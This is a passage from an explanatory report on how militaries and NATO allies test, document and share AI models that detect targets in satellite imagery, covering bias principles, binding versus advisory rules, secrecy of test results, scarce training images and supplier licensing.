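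The agency also warns that staff may lose their skills if they rely too much on AI, and advises continuous training with and without it. Keeping these skills matters because searching images by eye is one of the few ways to find what a model misses.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes bias mitigation among its six principles of responsible use. Members commit to taking active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and their data. This wording is broad enough to cover a model that misses launchers in snow as well as one that treats groups of people unfairly. It does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable.

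*The JAPCC AI Handbook*, from a NATO-linked centre for air power, offers commanders practical advice but is not official NATO policy. In it, Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems may fail unpredictably in conditions outside their training data, and they encourage commanders to demand transparency from suppliers. A commander could start by asking for detection rates in the region and season of the next operation.

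Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports a hypothetical case that Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, described at a conference in May 2026. Two allies have each trained a model on national images, with their own labelling rules and priorities. They send a NATO commander contradictory reports, and the commander has no basis for choosing between them. Lynch called for common documentation of AI models and agreed standards for training them, attributing their results and using their confidence scores. He expected the next three years to determine whether NATO sets such standards before the technology outpaces them.

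Suppose one ally reports a launcher in a snowy wood and another reports nothing. If documentation showed that the second ally's model detects only 30% of launchers in snow, a commander would know not to dismiss the first report just because the second ally found nothing. An analyst could check the image itself, but secrecy rules may prevent the allies from sharing it.

When two models give contradictory reports, the commander at least knows that something is wrong. If both models had trained mostly on summer images, both might miss the launcher, and the commander would receive two reports that none had been found. Common documentation could reveal this shared gap if it described the training images as well as each model's average accuracy.

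### Which requirements are binding

| Text or scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| US test manual | Binding within the Pentagon for the systems it covers, though officials can approve exceptions |
| Section 1533 of the US defence law | Binding on the Pentagon, with the framework due by June 2027 |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Binding within the Pentagon, but concerned mainly with speed |
| NGA accreditation | By invitation, with a possible advantage in competing for contracts |
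| US guidebook on tests during development | Advice |
| European Defence Agency risk list | Advice |
| NATO principles | A political commitment, which each member applies through its own rules |

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not fill the gap in Europe. In nuclear verification, outside experts have advised the IAEA to build its own benchmarks, but this is only a recommendation.

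### Secrecy, scarce targets and suppliers

Honest test reports are sensitive because an adversary who saw a model card showing a 65% detection rate in snow would know when to move its launchers. Sharing them within NATO is even harder because the alliance has 32 national classification systems, as Lynch pointed out. A trusted body could hold secret test images, run each ally's model on them and return only the detection rates by condition. Allies would still have to trust it with their models, and the weakest results would need the same protection as the images.

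The American manual already includes a similar arrangement within each programme, where a "trusted agent" helps the test organisations develop and maintain test data. This makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, but it does not create more examples of rare targets.

Developers have few pictures of rare targets and need them for both training and testing. In the Dutch experiment on military vehicles, a few more real photographs of each type greatly improved the detector, so holding photographs back for testing can weaken the model. Developers can use every picture for both purposes by rotating which ones they leave out of training, as the Missouri researchers did with missile sites. This estimates how well the training method works, but the final model, trained on all the pictures, still needs an independent test.

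The manual lets testers use synthetic (computer-made) data in the independent test set. The experiments with uranium containers and warships suggest that synthetic images can make a model look better or worse than it is, so test reports should list results for real and synthetic images in separate rows.

Suppliers may also refuse to disclose their training data. According to SpaceWatch.Global, NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told the annual GEOINT Symposium in May 2026 that the agency lacks the time and expertise to build the most advanced AI models from scratch. It therefore depends on companies to build them. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers are to help programme managers write access to training data and models into contracts. Courtney notes that the government often accepts ordinary commercial licences, which may restrict a model to particular programmes, users or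 environments. Older contracts can require a separate legal review before another service may use the model.

Testers without the training data can still measure detection rates by condition, but they cannot be sure which test sites are new to the model. They can reduce this problem by testing on sites built after the developer finished collecting training images. Enough new warehouses are built each year for such a test, but there may be no new enrichment plants.
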